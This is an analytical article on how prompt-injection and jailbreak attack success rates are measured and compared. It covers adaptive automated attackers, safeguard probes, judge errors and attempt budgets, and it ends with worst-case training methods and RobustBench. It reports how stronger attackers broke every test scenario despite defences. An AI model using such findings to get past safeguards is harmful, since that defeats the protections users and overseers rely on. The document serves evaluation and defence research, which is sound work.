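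Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern when operating a computer. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate without safeguards of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If this test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later computer-use tests did, the 200-attempt figures correspond to 11 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them, so the apparent benefit comes from three scenarios. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

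### The same model on a new benchmark

Anthropic stopped reporting ART in mid-2026. Its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the benchmark no longer showed much difference between them. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which draws on later competitions. Anthropic says the new scenarios are more varied and realistic, and that they show differences between models in fewer attempts.

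Replacing a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between models is reasonable, but results from the old and new benchmarks can't be compared directly. The attack success rate within ten attempts was 33.6% for Opus 4.5 on ART and 0.7% for Fable 5.1 on IPI. A reader can't tell from these numbers how much of the drop comes from a better model and how much from different attacks.

IPI has changed since Anthropic adopted it. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

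| Model | Version of the benchmark | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | July | – | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | – | 9.2% |

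Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. The main change was in the test, which had new attacks and, for the first time, ran with Anthropic's standard filters on. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's July result with Gemini 3.7 Flash's September result would therefore mean comparing two tests as well as two models. Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust in September, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

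The gap between two models' attack success rates also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's with one attempt and ten times Opus 5's with 15 attempts. Sol's rate with one attempt was also higher than Opus 5's with 15.

Fable 5.1's 0.1% comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, by Anthropic's count. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. That range is easily narrow enough to show that Fable 5.1 was more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attacks of this kind, but a successor that scored 0.05% might be no better.

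Several of these models already have successors. In late September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its system card. But it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models compared, so resistance to planted instructions doesn't guarantee resistance to a malicious user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

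### Which safeguards were on, and which model answered

Anthropic reports many of its prompt-injection results both with and without safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which inspect what an agent reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The results without safeguards are useful to a company that builds its own agent on the model and may not have these protections. The results with safeguards are closer to what people get when they use Anthropic's products. Claude Cowork, the product in the browsing test, always runs the probes, so its results without safeguards describe a configuration that no customer can use.

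Since September, even the results without probes have not measured the model alone, because Anthropic leaves on its filters for dangerous requests about cyberattacks and biology. These filters can send a request to an older model.

On the coding test, Fable 5.1's published attack success rate was 9.26% of attempts, but Opus 4.8, an older model, had answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered, and never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8.

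The 369 clean results are only modest evidence about Fable 5.1. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.8%. The filter had also removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, which may have carried the most effective injections.

The older model, Opus 4.8, probably explains a change in Opus 5's results too. Opus 5's attack success rate in the coding test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of its requests. Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to an older model, scored 0.3% both times. So a filter meant to prevent cyberattacks appears to have made prompt injections more likely to succeed. Users interact with the combined system, so the September figures describe their risk better than July's, but are less useful for judging whether a new model is more robust than the last one.

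### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Fixed benchmarks like ART and IPI replay old attacks, and Anthropic warns that such datasets can give "a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker instead changes its attacks based on how the target responds.

Tests that developers call adaptive differ in what the attacker adapts to. Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade improves by trial and error on the 40 test scenarios, but it practises on earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged against the new one. The attacks in September's browsing test were likewise developed against Claude Opus 4.7. For some earlier models, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly. When Opus 5 came out, the company was still setting up its bounty.

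In September, Anthropic reported results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The scenarios and the budget of 200 attempts per scenario were the same. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by how many of the 40 scenarios Shade broke.

| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
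|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate of the four models against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one, although the model hadn't changed. An attack success rate measures one model against one attacker, so a new attacker can change how the models rank.

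The last column also shows why a reader needs more than one kind of rate. The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, yet the attacker still broke every scenario within its 200 attempts. At 18% per attempt, an attacker would break a typical scenario after five or six tries. The probes would help a company a lot if it locks out an attacker after the first failed attempt, but much less if it never notices the failures.

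Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. These differences are a good reason not to read the 90.93% success rate as the chance that a real attack succeeds. The 2.68% rate doesn't measure that chance either, because it came from an attacker with the same advantages and less training.

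Other defences have had the same trouble. Nasr and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Anthropic cites, that adaptive attackers defeated a range of defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A low rate on a fixed test is useful evidence that known attacks no longer work, but weak evidence about an attacker who has time to study the system.

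A rate of zero needs the same care. In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 browsing environments. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the environments were a random sample of real situations, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of situations, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

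### When can two rates be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. A comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR validly measures its own probability.

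To define the probability, an evaluator needs a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker knows and may do. For an attacker with K attempts, the quantity of interest is then

α = the chance that, for a goal drawn from that population, at least one of K attempts truly succeeds

Two tests that use different values of K estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing their results to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fairer.

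Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 model responses to choose from for each request, while the other had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The first method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two rates.

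Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two older Llama models, using 100 harmful requests and varying how randomly the models chose their words. Over most of the range, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, but the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with the randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from zero to slightly above zero for others, and a small chance per response becomes a much larger chance over 49 responses. Two configurations of a model can therefore have the same success rate per attempt but very different success rates against an attacker who keeps trying.

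A shared budget isn't enough if the requests are poor examples of harm. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in its political activities category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering those two would have been proper behavior, but it would have raised the model's attack success rate.

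### Two equally safe systems that score 46% and 60%

Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked, and the judge is usually another language model. Let the hit rate be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For a single attempt per goal, the expected score is

expected ASR = hit rate × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α)

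Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both have a true attack success rate of 0.50. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but the kinds of mistakes it makes differ between the two.

| | True rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

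System B looks much less safe, although the two are identical. Using the same judge for both doesn't help, even if its overall accuracy is known to be the same on each. An evaluator would need the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate for each system. This has happened with Claude 2.1. Earlier researchers found that two judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

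As models get better at resisting attacks, the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of the reported successes. If a model's true attack success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about 91% of the reported successes will be mistakes.

A judge's errors also accumulate over attempts. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless attempts as failures, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to have failed in about 10% of scenarios after ten attempts and 87% after 200. Tests that allow many attempts therefore need a very reliable judge. When the harm is an action, such as sending a file to the wrong address, a program can check whether it happened, as in Anthropic's browsing test. It is harder for a program to check whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

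### Budgets and conversations that change the ranking

Even with a sound judge, the choice of budget can decide which attack looks strongest. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. They chose calls as the unit because every outside attacker has to make them and anyone can count them. Developers also restrict calls, through usage limits and account suspensions.

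On one small Llama model, the first of two attack methods had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for the second. After 100 calls, the second led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A developer that tested with only five calls would have underrated the method that works better for an attacker who makes many more. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against budget. They count the attacker's own use of language models separately, since two methods that make the same number of calls to the target can differ greatly in that use.

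Rankings can also change when an attacker can reply to the model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The attacker sent one message in the single-turn test and could respond to the model's replies in the multi-turn test.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
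| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same attack success rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice as high in multi-turn conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.89%. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The multi-turn rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on.

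Some of the differences must come from the tests rather than the extra turns. All three Amazon models had lower rates in conversations than on single messages, in one case by almost 35 points. An attacker can always open a conversation with the most effective single message, so extra turns alone shouldn't make attacks less successful. The two tests used different attacks, and Conley and Chang present their results as a comparison rather than an explanation of causes. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions used in products. The study is good evidence that a single-turn rate is a poor substitute for a multi-turn one, but it doesn't show how much the extra turns add to the danger.

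### What a usable report must state

A reader can use an attack success rate to compare models, or to judge the risk to a particular product, only if the developer states:

- what the attacker was trying to achieve, what it knew, and what it could control
- where the attacks came from, and whether the attacker adapted them to this model, to an older one or to none
- how many attempts and how many turns of conversation it had
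- the number of successes, attempts and scenarios, and how the successes were spread across scenarios
- which safeguards were on, and which model answered
- who or what judged success, and how often the judge was wrong for each model
- which version of the benchmark the developer used, and what had changed since the last one.

Anthropic's September system card describes a test of Opus 5 in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios it had been trained on, with reasoning, standard filters and probes switched on. The attacker succeeded in 18.21% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't give the judge's error rates or the number of successes in each scenario, so a reader can't tell whether a typical scenario took the attacker two attempts or 50.

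## Which training objectives would a tail metric favour?

A developer that wants a better score on a tail metric can keep training for the average and hope the tail improves too, or it can build the metric into the training objective, as ByteDance's researchers did with pass@k. Researchers have tried several such objectives on language models.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies, X and Y, which are versions of the same model. A common group makes up 90% of the inputs, and a rare group makes up the other 10%.

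| | Common group | Rare group | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 95% | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| Policy Y | 90% | 70% | 88% | 70% |

A mean objective favours X and a worst-group objective favours Y. Switching from X to Y lowers accuracy by five points in the common group and raises it by 25 in the rare one. The mean weights these changes by group size, so the drop counts for 4.5 points and the rise for 2.5. The worst-group objective puts no weight on the common group as long as accuracy is lower in the rare group. It would still favour Y if Y's accuracy in the common group were only 71%.

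Other tail metrics can rank the same two policies differently. If every input in a group has the same success rate, CVaR over the worst 10% of inputs ranks Y higher, and continues to do so until that fraction reaches 60%. Pass^8 ranks X higher, by 60% to 39%, because X is more reliable on the common inputs.

### Training for the worst group

The standard objective for worst-group accuracy is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss, a measure of its error. Group DRO instead looks for the parameters θ that solve

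min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g is the average loss in group g. An equivalent form gives each group a weight q_g, with weights that add up to one:

min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ) ]

The two forms agree because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The second form is easier to use in training because an algorithm can shift the weights gradually. At each step, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues takes an example from one group and does three things:

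1. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights move.
2. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. It updates the model on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

If the losses are policy X's error rates, 5% and 55%, and the weights start equal with η = 1, the rare group's weight is 62% after one update for each group. After five updates each, it would be 92% if the losses stayed the same. In practice the model improves on the rare group, so the gap between the losses narrows and the weights move more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping changed running time by less than 5%.

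Sagawa and colleagues also found that the objective often fails by itself in large networks. Such a network can learn its training examples almost perfectly, including those in the rare group. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing for the objective to improve, but the model still fails on new examples from the rare group. To fix this, they had to add strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, by either heavily penalising large parameter values or ending training early.

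They tested this on their bird photographs, celebrity hair colours and sentence pairs. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on new examples.

| Task | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Birds | Heavy penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Hair colour | Standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
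| Hair colour | Heavy penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | Standard | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Early end | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy only on the bird task with standard regularisation, but on all three tasks with strong regularisation, by up to 63 points. A strongly regularised model can't fit every training example, so the training objective determines which groups its errors fall in. Ordinary training concentrated them in the rare groups. On the hair-colour task, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points.

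Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Groups of people

When a language model learns people's preferences, the groups can be groups of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the min–max objective to survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on pairs of answers to the same question, and included the country in the prompt. The preferred answer was the one that most people in that country had chosen, and the other was a random alternative.

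Training gave more weight to the two of the five countries that started with lower accuracy than the rest. Compared with the same method without group weights, the worst-off country ended with higher accuracy and the five countries' losses were closer together. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when the groups are similar in size and equally hard to learn.

Their approach requires the developer to know each person's group and to have enough data from every group. Later work tries to reduce the data required. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward for each group from that group's data alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that people in different groups agree about many answers, so it learns the shared part of the reward from everyone's data.

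Some methods with similar names address a different worst case. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method that protects training against errors in how annotators or reward models rank a list of answers. The method made training more reliable when rankings were noisy, but a developer couldn't expect it to raise accuracy for a neglected country.

### Groups of tasks

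Groups of tasks are easier to define, because the developer already knows which dataset each problem came from. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on number puzzles, logic puzzles and visual patterns written as text. They adapted GRPO to favour the task with the lowest reward.

They had to solve three problems first. GRPO's loss can be zero whether every sampled answer is right or every one is wrong, so it can't distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it always fails. They set the task weights from the rewards instead. Second, when they trained strictly for the worst task, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and the number puzzles got almost none after the early steps. They prevented this by also considering how fast each task was improving. Third, many pattern problems gave no learning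 signal because all the sampled answers earned the same reward. Raising the pattern task's weight had little effect until they drew extra problems to replace the ones that gave no signal.

With three tasks, the method achieved higher worst-task and average accuracy than four alternatives. With nine tasks (an easy, a medium and a hard version of each), average accuracy fell as the emphasis on the worst task increased. The setting that most favoured the worst task raised worst-task accuracy to 46.3%, 16 points above ordinary GRPO and six above DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips problems without a learning signal.

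Worst-group training doesn't always need more compute to reach a given goal. On a mixture of mathematics, patterns and science questions, a seven-billion-parameter model reached a worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours with worst-group training, compared with 13.3 hours with DAPO.

A group can also have the worst score because no model could do better on it. If 40% of the tasks in a group have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 60% there, and a worst-group objective may keep concentrating on that group long after there is nothing left to learn. One alternative is to minimise the largest regret, the gap between a model's result and the best achievable one. A perfect model has zero regret in every group. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret for a related problem, in which the developer isn't sure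 that the learned reward matches what people want. It argues that the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark there.

### Training without known groups

If nobody has labelled the groups, an algorithm can form them from the model's own results. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues at Tencent sorted mathematics problems by how often at least one of eight attempts had recently succeeded, and moved problems between groups as the model improved. They then gave more weight in training to groups with a high average loss.

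In a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% after ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler class-based form of group DRO, and 39.6% with the new method. The simpler form ended up concentrating on about 12 groups, while the new method stayed spread across about 24 by averaging each group's loss over time. Without averaging, an algorithm will react to noise, because a group with only a few problems in a batch can look like the worst by chance.

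Difficulty is only a partial substitute for a label. If a model fails most questions in Welsh, those questions will fall into the hard groups and get more weight. But so will faulty problems and problems far beyond the model's ability, and the algorithm can't distinguish the three. A developer whose leaderboard reported accuracy by language would still do better with the language labels.

### Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

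For CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes, Ren and colleagues derive the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model so that CVaR rises:

−(1/α) · E[ max(v − R, 0) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here R is the reward for answer y to problem x, v is the α-quantile of the rewards, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. The minus sign makes answers with rewards below v less likely, in proportion to how far below they are. Answers with rewards above v have zero weight.

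This is why CVaR training discards most of its samples. With α at 1%, at most about ten of every 1,000 sampled answers affect the update, and the rest only help to locate the threshold v. The factor 1/α multiplies the contributions of those ten by 100, which makes the update noisy. To get 1,000 useful answers, the developer has to pay to generate about 100,000 samples.

Right-or-wrong rewards cause a further problem. If a model fails a fraction f of the time, its CVaR is 1 − f/α when f is below α, and zero otherwise. With α at 10%, a model's CVaR is zero whether it fails 20% or 15% of the time, so training gets no signal from an improvement from one to the other. Plain CVaR can't help a model until it fails less than 10% of the time.

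Ren and colleagues avoid this by grouping questions into bundles of five, whose combined scores run from 0 to 5. They also soften the objective by giving extra weight to the lowest fifth of scores, ordinary weight to the middle three fifths, and no weight to only the top fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% accuracy on six sets of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO.

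The size of this gain is uncertain because about 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from two 30-question tests, on which the model got eight more questions right in total. The training curves are better evidence that the objective worked as intended. They show almost the same average reward as under GRPO, but a clearly better lower tail. Reversing the weights, so that the top fifth counted most, sped up progress for the first 50 steps but lowered final accuracy on MATH from about 56% to about 54%. Without bundling, the method averaged 65.8% on two easier tests, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%. With bundles of five questions, it averaged 68.3%.

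Ren and colleagues take the tail over bundles of questions. Liu and colleagues take it over many answers to the same request, so their objective penalises a model that is usually harmless but occasionally gives a terrible answer. They then average over requests, so a request that always gets a bad answer has no extra weight.

The experiment compared models with 70 million parameters, trained at different values of α, on three tasks: answering potentially harmful requests, continuing text without toxic language, and writing positive film reviews. Each cell shows the average score over the worst 20% of answers, then over the worst 80%. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

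| Task | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| Toxic language | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the tail in all three tasks and did not lower the broader average on the two safety tasks. On film reviews the broader average was 0.10 lower, but scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The scores also come from the same kind of automatic grader that supplied the training reward, so they may overstate how safe the answers are.

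A developer may not know which α its customers want. Liu and colleagues' method trains one model at several values of α and lets the user choose a value for each request. With α at 20%, it scored 8.54 on harmful requests, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that value. A developer could use the method to offer a cautious setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction.

### Training against an attacker

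The matching objective for resistance to attacks is adversarial training, which contains a search for failures:

min over θ of E over scenarios x of [ max over attacks a in A(x) of L(θ; x, a) ]

A(x) is the set of attacks allowed in scenario x, such as any text that fits in an email, and L is high when the attack succeeds. Training alternates between an inner search and an outer update. During the search, the model stays fixed while an attacker, usually another model, makes several attempts at each scenario and keeps the most successful one. The update then holds those attacks fixed and trains the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. The search then repeats, because the updated model may resist the old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones.

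Group DRO finds the worst group by checking every group on a short list. An attacker can try only some of the possible emails, so the strongest attack it finds may be much weaker than the strongest one that exists. The objective then looks solved when it isn't. Gray Swan's earlier attacker rarely beat Claude Opus 5, so training against it would have produced few failures to learn from, but a stronger version of the same attacker usually succeeded.

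The search also takes a lot of compute. Ten attempts at each scenario require ten attacks from the attacker, ten responses from the model and ten verdicts from a judge, all before the model learns anything. Ordinary tasks also have to stay in the training mix so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Whether a leaderboard favours this objective depends on how it runs its attacks. If it replays a fixed set of attacks, a developer can lower the attack success rate through ordinary training on similar ones. The inner search becomes valuable when the leaderboard's attacker adapts to each model.

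The number of attempts allowed affects which weaknesses are worth fixing. Suppose a leaderboard reports the share of scenarios broken within 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, halving that chance cuts the share from 87% to 63%. If each attempt has a 50% chance, lowering it to 40% has almost no effect, because the attacker will still almost always succeed within 100 attempts. A developer training for this score would first secure the scenarios that were already nearly secure, just as training for pass^k favours tasks that a model has nearly mastered.

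### Rewarding consistent behaviour

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) trains agents with a reward for consistency across runs. The measure behind the reward compares repeated runs of the same task. At each step, it estimates how much the agent's actions differ in meaning, using a language tool that tests whether one statement follows from another, so two differently worded actions can count as the same. Training with this reward made agents' behaviour vary less on several benchmarks and with models of several sizes.

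A developer can measure consistency without knowing the right answer, and so can use it on tasks that no program can check. But a consistency reward favours an agent that makes the same mistake every time as much as one that always succeeds. Lowering a task's success rate from 40% to zero would raise Rabanser and colleagues' outcome-consistency score from 0.04 to 1. A developer would therefore have to reward correctness too, at least on tasks where it can check the answers.

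### Changing the data instead

Policy X does better than policy Y on the mean objective because the rare group makes up only a tenth of the inputs. If the group made up more than a sixth, Y would do better. A developer could therefore get Y without changing the objective, by collecting more data from the rare group or sampling its existing data from that group more often.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the simpler version, which samples every group equally often during training. They tuned each method separately, so these worst-group accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones.

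| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the improvement from group DRO. On the sentence pairs, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because the model fitted the smallest group very closely and did worse on the others. Equal sampling corrects for a group's size but not its difficulty, whereas group DRO adjusts to each group's loss.

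Better weights might have worked on the sentence pairs, but finding them is hard. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for simple (convex) models, some fixed set of weights gives the same result as training for the worst case. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and calculating them when they do requires solving the worst-case problem first.

Panaganti and colleagues made another comparison at equal compute. One version of their method gave hard groups more weight. The other kept the weights unchanged and moved sampled attempts from easy problems to those where more attempts would make the update less noisy. The table shows average pass@8 over several reasoning benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

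| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | More weight on hard groups | More attempts where useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The two versions gained about the same amount, so a developer could get most of this benefit without a worst-group objective. The figures come from the best point in each training run, which inflates the results for all three methods. They are also averages over whole benchmarks, and Panaganti and colleagues' worst-group result on MATH covers only the version that reweights groups. The version that reallocates attempts might improve the weakest group's results less than it improves the average.

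## Have benchmarks of worst-case performance changed training before?

Developers can already train models for the worst group or the worst attack, and earlier leaderboards offer some evidence of whether worst-case scores lead them to do so. RobustBench ranked image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its entrants trained against attacks, but there is little sign that developers of commercial vision systems did the same. WILDS ranked models by their performance on neglected or unfamiliar data, where ordinary training usually did as well as methods designed for such data. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies trained their released language models against prompt injection, and some published how often such attacks succeeded. None of these cases clearly isolates the effect of the scores, because researchers had developed the training methods before the leaderboards appeared.

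### RobustBench and image classifiers

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. By 2020 thousands of papers had addressed this problem, and many of the defences they proposed had failed against better attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard to identify the defences that worked.

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Its most popular track uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker knows everything about the model and may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The score takes the worst case for each image, then averages over all the images.

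Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Each attack targets only the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. A better attack might still succeed on an image where all four fail, so the published score is an upper limit on the true one. One published defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running the last attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.4%.

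The organisers responded with entry rules that excluded models that give an attacker no gradients to follow, behave randomly, or run an optimisation while classifying an image. In their experience, such defences mostly made standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

The best entries all used variants of adversarial training based on projected gradient descent. For each training image, the algorithm makes a series of small changes that increase the model's error, and after each change it brings the image back within the permitted limit. It then updates the model on the altered image. This is the search-and-update procedure of the min–max objective, applied to pixels instead of emails. Entrants improved on it by using extra data, stopping training early, and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training.

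The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track rose from 66.6% in 2021 to 75.3% in 2024. Researchers cited the leaderboard as the state of the art, so it probably focused their effort on improving adversarial training. Adversarial training was already the standard defence, so the leaderboard didn't lead them to choose it. The entry rules also excluded several competing defences.

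### What the robust classifiers gave up

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images but rarely compare it with an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench.

| Track | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Points lost against the same design | Points lost against the best ordinary model |
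|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

On the main CIFAR-10 track, ordinary networks of the same designs typically classify 96% of unaltered images correctly, so losing eight points triples the error rate from 4% to 12%.

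The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers a model's score, because the best ordinary model often has a better design as well. The column before it is fairer, but it covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published score for the same design. Bunzel took those scores from other people's work instead of retraining the networks, so some of the difference may come from how each network was trained. The most robust models had a smaller gap than the average entry. The top ten on the main CIFAR-10 track scored about six points below the best ordinary model, but the top ten on CIFAR-100 were still 21 points below the best ordinary model there.

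Adversarial training had other side effects. Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust CIFAR-10 models were underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 points, compared with four for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence afterwards removed much of the difference. Other side effects were beneficial, though the leaderboard's main score didn't measure them. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on blurred or noisy images, and their robustness was more even across kinds of object.

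### Did vision products follow?

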